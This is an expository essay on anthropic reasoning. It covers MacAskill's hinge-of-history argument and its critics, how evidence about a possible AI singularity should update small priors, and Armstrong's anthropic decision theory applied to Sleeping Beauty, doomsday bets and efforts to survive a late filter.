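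He leans towards a third possibility, that we have much less influence than we think. Perhaps we can do no more about the dangers of our time than a herd of triceratops could about an approaching asteroid. Invented figures show how this would help. Suppose we start 95% confident of a long history and think it equally likely that our influence is real or illusory. Suppose also that, if it is illusory, 1% of all people live at a time that wrongly seems decisive. The table applies SSA to the fact that our time seems decisive and ignores birth ranks.

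| History | Our influence | Beforehand | Chance of seeming this important | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Real | 2.5% | 10% | 33% |
| Long | Real | 47.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Short | Illusory | 2.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Long | Illusory | 47.5% | 1% | 63% |

The chance of a long history falls only to 64%, rather than to 1.9%. But it becomes very unlikely both that history is long and that we can do something about it. The result depends heavily on how often people wrongly think they live at a decisive time.

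### Are we among the most influential people ever?

William MacAskill, another philosopher, thinks people often make this mistake. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he considers the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it for later. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, under SSA each of us has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is still one in 100 million.

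SIA makes no difference here because the claim already assumes a vast future, which excludes the short histories that SIA would make less likely.

MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, a mistake in our reasoning is the more likely explanation. He quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler more than 2,000 years ago to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

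In a reply, Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition changes the subject. People who call our time decisive usually mean that humanity may not survive it, whereas MacAskill's claim includes a guarantee that humanity does survive. If we are unsure how many people will live from now on, the probability of being among the million most influential of them is the average of $1/N$, where $N$ is their number in millions. This can be enormously larger than one divided by the average of $N$. With a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, it is at least

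$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} \approx 0.000013,$$

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lower figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from short futures, though. MacAskill's tiny number still applies to the claim that we are extremely influential *and* that a vast future follows.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the uniform prior itself, in a comment on MacAskill's earlier post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or if somebody gains permanent control over its values, there is no later chance for the same thing to happen. Ord therefore thinks that the prior should fall as time goes on. He uses a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which says that if an event has not happened in $n$ periods, its chance of happening in the next one is

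$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries and estimates that this century contains about a twentieth of human history so far. That raises the chance to 5%, or to 2.5% with the starting prior he prefers. Ord points out that Gott's rule leads to the same kind of prior.

MacAskill replies that such a rule would have predicted a decisive event long ago. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one. The rule is updated after each century without a decisive event, so the probability it gives for one in the next century has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,002. But someone who finds the initial probability absurd has little reason to trust the later one.

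Most of the improbability in MacAskill's prior comes from our being early, which is the subject of the doomsday argument, and much less comes from the singularity. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 117 billion is only about one in nine trillion, but nobody doubts that we would be early in such a future. Suppose that the million most influential people all live among those first 117 billion. Someone who knows that they are early too then has one chance in 117,000 of being among the million. If the influential people are all alive at the time of a singularity, that person's chance of being alive then is about one in 14.

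This depends on whether early people are likely to be the most influential, and MacAskill gives some reasons to think they are. Civilisation is still small and confined to one planet, so one person's resources are an unusually large share of the total. Growth is also unusually fast and can't stay that way. If it continued at just 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would have to produce $10^{19}$ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. If critical inventions decide the future, we should expect to make them during a period of rapid growth.

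MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but doubts that they are alive now. He argues that growing knowledge has made people steadily better at influencing the long-term future since 1600, and that our successors will know more than we do. Mogensen finds this trend surprising, because earlier people help to determine what later people know, want and can do. He thinks the trend appears only because MacAskill counts much of earlier people's influence as investment and excludes it.

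### Are people who ask this question bound to be early?

*The Meta-Anthropic Argument* (2026), an online essay, offers a simpler explanation of why we find ourselves before humanity spreads to the stars. People wonder about their place in history soon after they discover science, when they have no better way to forecast the future. Later generations will know much more and will rarely need to ask. So we should compare ourselves only with people who ask this question, most of whom live early, rather than with everyone who will ever live.

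Whether this works depends on how rarely later people ask. Let $R$ be the number of people in a long history divided by the number who live early, and let $a$ be how often later people ask the question compared with early people. The chance that a random person who asks it lives early is

$$P(\text{early} \mid \text{asks}) = \frac{1}{1+a(R-1)}.$$

If $R$ is 1,000 and later people ask as often as we do, the chance is one in 1,000. If they ask a tenth as often, it is about one in 100. It rises to a half if they ask a thousandth as often, and to certainty if they never ask. With the trillion trillion people in MacAskill's example, later people would have to ask about ten trillion times less often than we do for the chance to reach a half.

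That is a lot to expect. People who live after a singularity won't wonder whether one is coming, but they may still wonder how long their civilisation will last, and some may study the doomsday argument as history. If one in a thousand of 200 trillion people did so, that would be 200 billion people, more than have been born so far. The explanation also requires a reference class of only people who ask the question, so someone who prefers a wider class has no reason to accept it.

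It does better with the narrower question of whether a singularity is about to happen, because only people who live before one need to ask that. But it doesn't explain why we should be only decades away. If a singularity typically came 5,000 years after people first imagined one, most of the people who asked would live thousands of years before it.

### When direct evidence outweighs a small prior

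Strong evidence can outweigh a sampling prior. In Alexander's example, a newborn baby has about a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, but that number would hardly matter if the baby could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. Suppose that one window in a hundred in Los Angeles has a view of the sign, and one in a billion elsewhere has a view of something that looks just like it. Such a view is then ten million times likelier in Los Angeles, which turns odds of 2,000 to 1 against being there into odds of 5,000 to 1 in favour. A reader of deBoer's essay similarly points out that the rarity of plane crashes shouldn't reassure passengers who have just seen a wing come off.

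The strength of the evidence that we live at the most influential time in history depends on how often we would see it if we didn't. In his 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly have such evidence, and that people in one of the past hundred centuries had equally convincing evidence but were wrong. The evidence is then 100 times likelier if the claim is true, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He considers one false alarm in a hundred centuries a cautious estimate, since people could have made the same mistake during the Reformation, the world wars or the rise of several religions. With ten false alarms, the evidence would raise the prior only to about 1 in 10,000.

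These figures apply to a general impression that one's own time is momentous, and more specific evidence should produce fewer false alarms. During the Reformation there were no machines starting to do scientific research, so that period isn't a good guide to how often people misread this kind of evidence. The relevant figure is the chance of seeing such machines in a world where no singularity follows within our lifetimes. That chance could still be high if progress tends to stall after an impressive start.

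MacAskill now takes the possibility of a rapid transition much more seriously. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he had changed his view and that human-level AI might arrive within three to five years, with an explosion in AI capabilities soon afterwards. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. The strength of this evidence depends on how good their argument is about what such AI could do, and on how close such AI seems to be.

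Others think the transition has already begun. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, asks how to get used to "living through the singularity". As a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, he can see developments that outsiders can't, and he reports that AI is starting to cause large changes there. But somebody in his position might well feel this way even if progress were about to stall. Suppose he had a 90% chance of writing such an essay if a singularity is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. His essay would then triple the odds of a singularity, raising Alexander's 30% to 56% but deBoer's 0.03% only to 0.1%.

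The table shows how stronger evidence would change each prior. The first prior is for being among the million most influential people ever, the second is for living in the most influential century, and the others are for living at the time of a decisive event.

| Prior | Evidence 3 times likelier if true | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
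| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.03% (share of years) | 0.1% | 3% | 77% |
| 7% (share of people) | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 30% (Alexander's estimate) | 56% | 98% | 99.98% |

Four independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if a singularity is coming than if one isn't, would together give the factor of 10,000. Opinions from people who read the same papers and work at the same few companies aren't independent, so we can't simply multiply their factors. Measurements of what AI systems can do, or of how fast research is moving, are less likely to share a mistake.

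With evidence that strong, even someone who starts from deBoer's prior should think a singularity in their lifetime is more likely than not. They could still doubt that they will have any influence over it, since most people alive during the industrial revolution had very little say in how it went.

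## What should one do when the sampling rules disagree?

No experiment has settled whether SSA or SIA is right, but people still have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. Choosing a rule wouldn't fully determine that decision, because two people who use different rules can still act alike if they also disagree about whether to take responsibility for what others in the same position do. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) proposes looking for the best decision directly, without the probabilities that SSA and SIA assign.

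Someone who follows anthropic decision theory takes the odds that an outsider would give to each possible world, and asks which policy would have the best results on average if everyone in their position followed it. They don't ask how likely they are to be in each world. Armstrong describes the theory as a special case of updateless decision theory, a 2009 approach in which one follows the plan that looked best before one saw the evidence.

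### Decisions that go together

Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it falls. If it falls tails, they also wipe her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She can't tell the days apart, so she will buy either every time or never. At a price of $x$, the policy of buying has an expected return of

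$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac12\,x = 1-\tfrac32 x,$$

which is positive up to a price of two thirds of a pound. Somebody who used SIA, and so thought tails twice as likely as heads, would bet in the same way.

But suppose Beauty treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares how well they do on average. Her gain on tails is then $1-x$ instead of $2(1-x)$, and she will pay only up to 50 pence, as if she used SSA. The difference comes only from her aims, because she gives the coin the same outsider's odds in both cases.

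Beauty can commit to a policy on Sunday, but nobody existed before the first human birth to choose a policy for everyone. Armstrong covers such cases with a further principle, that people who face the same choices with the same odds and consequences should decide in the same way, whether or not an earlier self made a plan. In support, he points out that Beauty would have no reason, before deciding, to pay to get back her memories of Sunday.

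The calculation also relies on Beauty's two choices being linked. Armstrong defines a linking as a limit on the combinations of choices that two people could make. Some linkings are self-confirming, meaning that they come true if both people believe in them. For example, if two people who reason alike both assume that they will make the same choice, they will. If they both assume that they will make opposite choices, they will still make the same choice, so the assumption is false. A follower of the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would accept it too.

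### Two questions about the chance of doom

Armstrong's post *Solving the Doomsday argument* applies similar thinking to birth ranks. If history ran many times, ending after 200 billion people in half the runs and after 200 trillion in the other half, then half of all the people with our birth rank would live in short histories, because each history contains one such person. SIA gives the same answer.

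If we pick one person at random from each history and keep only the histories where that person has our birth rank, 1,000 in every 1,001 of those histories are short, which is the SSA answer. Armstrong thinks this would be the right question if a time traveller had picked you at random from all of history, and that the result would then be a bad sign for the future. No time traveller has, so he concludes that the doomsday argument fails. A supporter of SSA can reply that finding oneself to be a particular person is like being picked, so the frequencies alone don't settle the dispute.

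In *Anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong writes that he used to think questions about anthropic probability had no answer. He now thinks there are several questions, each with its own answer, and that the relevant one depends on the decision one faces.

### A bet on the smaller total

Suppose a machine programmed with the number of people who will ever live offers to sell a ticket to the person with our birth rank. The ticket pays 1 if the total is 200 billion and nothing if it is 200 trillion, the two totals in Olum's example. Beforehand, the two totals are equally likely. The seller is a machine so that nobody else gains or loses.

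A buyer who values total welfare expects to gain

$$\tfrac12(1-x) - \tfrac12\,x = \tfrac12 - x,$$

and will pay up to 1/2. A buyer who values average welfare divides each result by the number of people who ever live:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1-x}{2\times10^{11}} - \tfrac12\cdot\frac{x}{2\times10^{14}}.$$

This is positive up to a price of 1000/1001, or about 0.999. If history is short, the buyer's gain is averaged over 200 billion people. If it is long, the loss is averaged over a thousand times as many, so it hardly affects the average.

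Both buyers start by giving the two futures even odds. An onlooker who thought they were only trying to make money would conclude that the first rejects the doomsday argument and the second is almost certain of doom. Someone who cares only about their own money would also pay up to 1/2, since the person with our rank exists in both futures.

The price changes if the machine offers tickets to more people.

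| Who can buy a ticket | Highest price, valuing the total | Highest price, valuing the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the person with our birth rank | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| Each of the first 200 billion people | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| Everyone who ever lives | 1/1001 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a long history has a thousand times as many losing tickets as a short history has winning tickets. The prices match what SIA and SSA imply for people who don't yet know their birth rank.

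The high price in the first row does not depend on the buyer's place in history. A trustee who stood outside history, valued average welfare and bought the ticket on the buyer's behalf would pay just as much. In *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong likewise attributes the effect to the preferences of people who value the average.

He also works out how such a person would appear to others. Let $p$ be the probability they give to a long history. In bets on humanity's survival, they act like somebody who values the total and gives it a probability of

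$$p' = \frac{p/N_L}{(1-p)/N_S + p/N_L}.$$

With the totals above and $p$ at 99%, $p'$ is 9%, the same figure that someone who accepts the doomsday argument gets in Olum's example. According to *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, bets on events unconnected with survival are unaffected, as under the original argument.

The reference class problem also returns as the question of whose welfare to average. If the buyer also counts the 100 million billion mammals of the past ten million years, the total number of humans makes almost no difference to the number of individuals, and the highest price falls from 0.999 to about 0.5005. Whose welfare to count seems easier to argue about than the reference class, because people can give moral reasons for caring about animals.

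A reader asked Armstrong what his theory implies for the universal doomsday argument. Suppose that the share of civilisations that grow large is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that large civilisations have a billion times as many people as small ones, and that one person in each civilisation can buy a ticket that pays out if their own civilisation grows large. Someone who values total welfare will pay up to half the payout for the ticket. Someone who values average welfare across the universe divides the total gain by the average population of a civilisation, and will pay only up to 4.8% of the payout. This matches the 4.8% chance that Gerig and colleagues calculated for our own civilisation growing large.

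Valuing the average has other strange results. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, a world government tries to prevent painful but survivable bursts of gamma rays by promising to create a great many extra people if the bursts happen. *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* points out that the promise makes sense to someone who values the average. It can't stop the bursts, but the extra people would lower the average suffering. Many people would take that as a reason not to value the average.

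### Is it worth fighting a late filter?

In the invented example of early and late filters, the theory suggests that working to reduce risks is still worthwhile, at least to someone who values the total, even though a late filter leaves us very little chance of expanding.

Suppose every civilisation at our stage can make an effort that multiplies its chance of expanding by 1.1. This is a natural assumption if the effort helps with one of several independent threats. For instance, raising the chance of surviving a singularity from 50% to 55% multiplies the chance of expanding by 1.1, however deadly the other threats are.

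| | Early filter | Late filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilisations per galaxy that face the choice | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Chance of expanding without the effort | 10% | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of expanding with it | 11% | 1.1 in a billion |
| Extra expanding civilisations per galaxy | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If the filter is late, each civilisation gains $10^8$ times less, but $10^8$ times as many civilisations make the choice. If they all choose as we do, the expected number of extra survivors is the same as if the filter is early.

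The total sacrifice isn't the same, however, because ten million civilisations make the effort instead of a tenth of one. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* advises acting as though the multiverse is very large, since our choices have more effect in that case, but the sacrifices they require are also larger. Let $c$ be the sacrifice the effort requires of each civilisation and $V$ the value of one more expanding civilisation. At even odds between the two filters, the effort gains $0.001V$ per galaxy and requires a sacrifice of about five million times $c$, so it is worthwhile only if $V$ exceeds five billion times $c$.

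Suppose the effort uses a thousandth of the total welfare a small civilisation ever has. If an expanding civilisation has a million times as many people, with lives just as good, $V$ is only a billion times $c$, and the effort isn't worth making. If it has $10^{20}$ times as many people, at the low end of the Reducing Suffering estimates, the effort is worthwhile by a factor of about twenty trillion.

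The effort may also achieve less than a tenth, especially if our influence is as small as *Doomsday rings twice* suggests. If the effort were a thousand times less effective, $V$ would have to be a thousand times larger.

Someone who values the average quality of lives would see no benefit in the effort if lives were equally good everywhere, because an extra civilisation wouldn't change the average. They would have a reason to make the effort if later lives would be better than ours, or if the end of a civilisation would involve a great deal of suffering.

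A reader of *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* offers a starker case. Of 1,000 civilisations, 999 will die out whatever they do, and one can survive if it spends enormous sums on prevention. None of them knows whether it is the one that can survive. If they all decide they are almost certainly doomed and throw parties instead, nobody survives. Armstrong accepts this as an illustration of his theory, but says it resembles the presumptuous philosopher more than the doomsday argument. Each civilisation expects to fail but tries anyway because it cares about the one that will succeed.

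The theory can favour the short term. *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* considers whether to spend money on helping people now, for instance with mosquito nets, or to keep it for twenty years when extinction may come in ten. Suppose that 90% of civilisations die out before the twenty years are up if the filter is late, and none do if it is early. If we think only about our own civilisation and give the filters even odds, we have a 55% chance of surviving, so waiting is worthwhile if the money would do 1.8 times as much good later. But nearly all the civilisations that face this choice are in the late-filter world, where only a tenth survive. Someone who counts them all should therefore wait only if the money would do about ten times as much good.

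### Counting the other civilisations twice

The effort against the filter also shows that belief and linkage can substitute for each other. The table gives the minimum value of an extra expanding civilisation, as a multiple of the effort's cost, that would make the effort worthwhile.

| Odds between the early and late filters | Whose choices count | Value needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | Only ours | 200 times the cost |
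| Even | Every civilisation's | 5 billion times |
| 100 million to 1 for late, from SIA | Only ours | 5 billion times |
| 100 million to 1 for late, from SIA | Every civilisation's | 10 billion times |

The middle rows show that using the number of civilisations to change the odds gives the same result as using it to multiply the consequences. The last row does both, so it counts the number twice. This only doubles the answer here, because the effort produces as many survivors in one world as in the other, but double counting can cause larger errors in other cases.

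The philosopher Rachael Briggs devised a pair of bets that show this. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she takes every bet, she ends up $5 down whichever way the coin fell. Suppose she wakes, gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also counts the winnings from both days. She then values the second bet at

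$$\tfrac13\cdot(-20) + \tfrac23\cdot(5+5) = 0,$$

so a few cents extra will persuade her to take it. If she made only one of these two adjustments, she would refuse.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that this isn't a good reason to give up either adjustment. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. If Beauty can make a binding commitment on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet. If she can't, she should act on what she believes once she is awake, regardless of the plan she would have preferred on Sunday. This also challenges Armstrong, who asks people to follow a plan from a point of view that nobody ever had in the case of birth ranks.

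Changing the goal can also remove the conflict. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) finds that when Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, the bets she makes on waking match the ones she would have planned.

### Are distant civilisations really linked to ours?

Under causal decision theory, one should consider only the effects of one's choice. Beauty's choice on Monday doesn't cause her choice on Tuesday, so on this view she shouldn't count both. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for her problem, and cites Briggs's point that the same factors will influence her on both days.

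That is convincing for one woman on two days, but much less so for species that evolved separately, want different things and don't know Armstrong's theory. The theory allows for people who aren't identical, but even small differences cause trouble. In one of his examples, each of two people has an even chance of valuing a coupon at five pence more than its face value. They can count on making the same choice except within a five-pence range of prices, where one might want to buy and the other might not. Armstrong leaves aside linkings that are only probable, and doesn't say how people who would prefer different linkings should agree on one.

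If the same fraction of civilisations is linked to ours in the early-filter and late-filter worlds, the gains and costs shrink together and the comparison between the two worlds stays the same. If no civilisations are linked to ours, only our own choice counts, and the value needed is either 200 or five billion times the cost, depending on whether we use SIA. We then have to choose a sampling rule, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

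### What about people who only want to know?

Several readers object that the theory mixes up ethics with a question of fact. One defender replies with the example of a coin toss in which you win $100 if you correctly guess heads, and two strangers win $100 each if you correctly guess tails. Your best guess depends on how much you care about strangers, and nobody thinks this is a problem for decision theory. That is fair, but we know the chance of heads is 1/2 without asking about anybody's values. The critics want to know the chance that humanity has a short future in the same way.

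Values may not give a definite answer either, particularly for selfish people. Suppose a coin toss creates one copy of Beauty on heads and two on tails, and each copy is offered the original coupon. Armstrong finds that a selfish copy will pay up to 50 pence if she regards whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person would have the same mind. If she cares only about her own body, which might not have existed on heads, she will pay up to two thirds of a pound. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept.

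Infinite populations are another problem. Armstrong says his theory still works for them if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. But a reader of *Solving the Doomsday argument* points out that an enormous universe may reach that limit whether its civilisations die young or grow large, and the theory then gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Armstrong agrees that nobody has solved the infinite case in general.

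Another reader, who recommends the theory for questions about betting, says that believing doom is near is different from betting on it out of concern for the average. The original argument was about belief and didn't involve anyone's moral views. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* likewise calls it bizarre to adjust beliefs about the world to fit how altruistic one is. Armstrong has said that seven philosophy journals rejected his paper, some because reviewers thought it unimportant and others because reviewers were committed to asking about probabilities.

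His frequency questions come closest to answering these critics. Someone who wants to know whether most civilisations die young, but has no decision to make, can calculate both frequencies but has no aim by which to choose between them.
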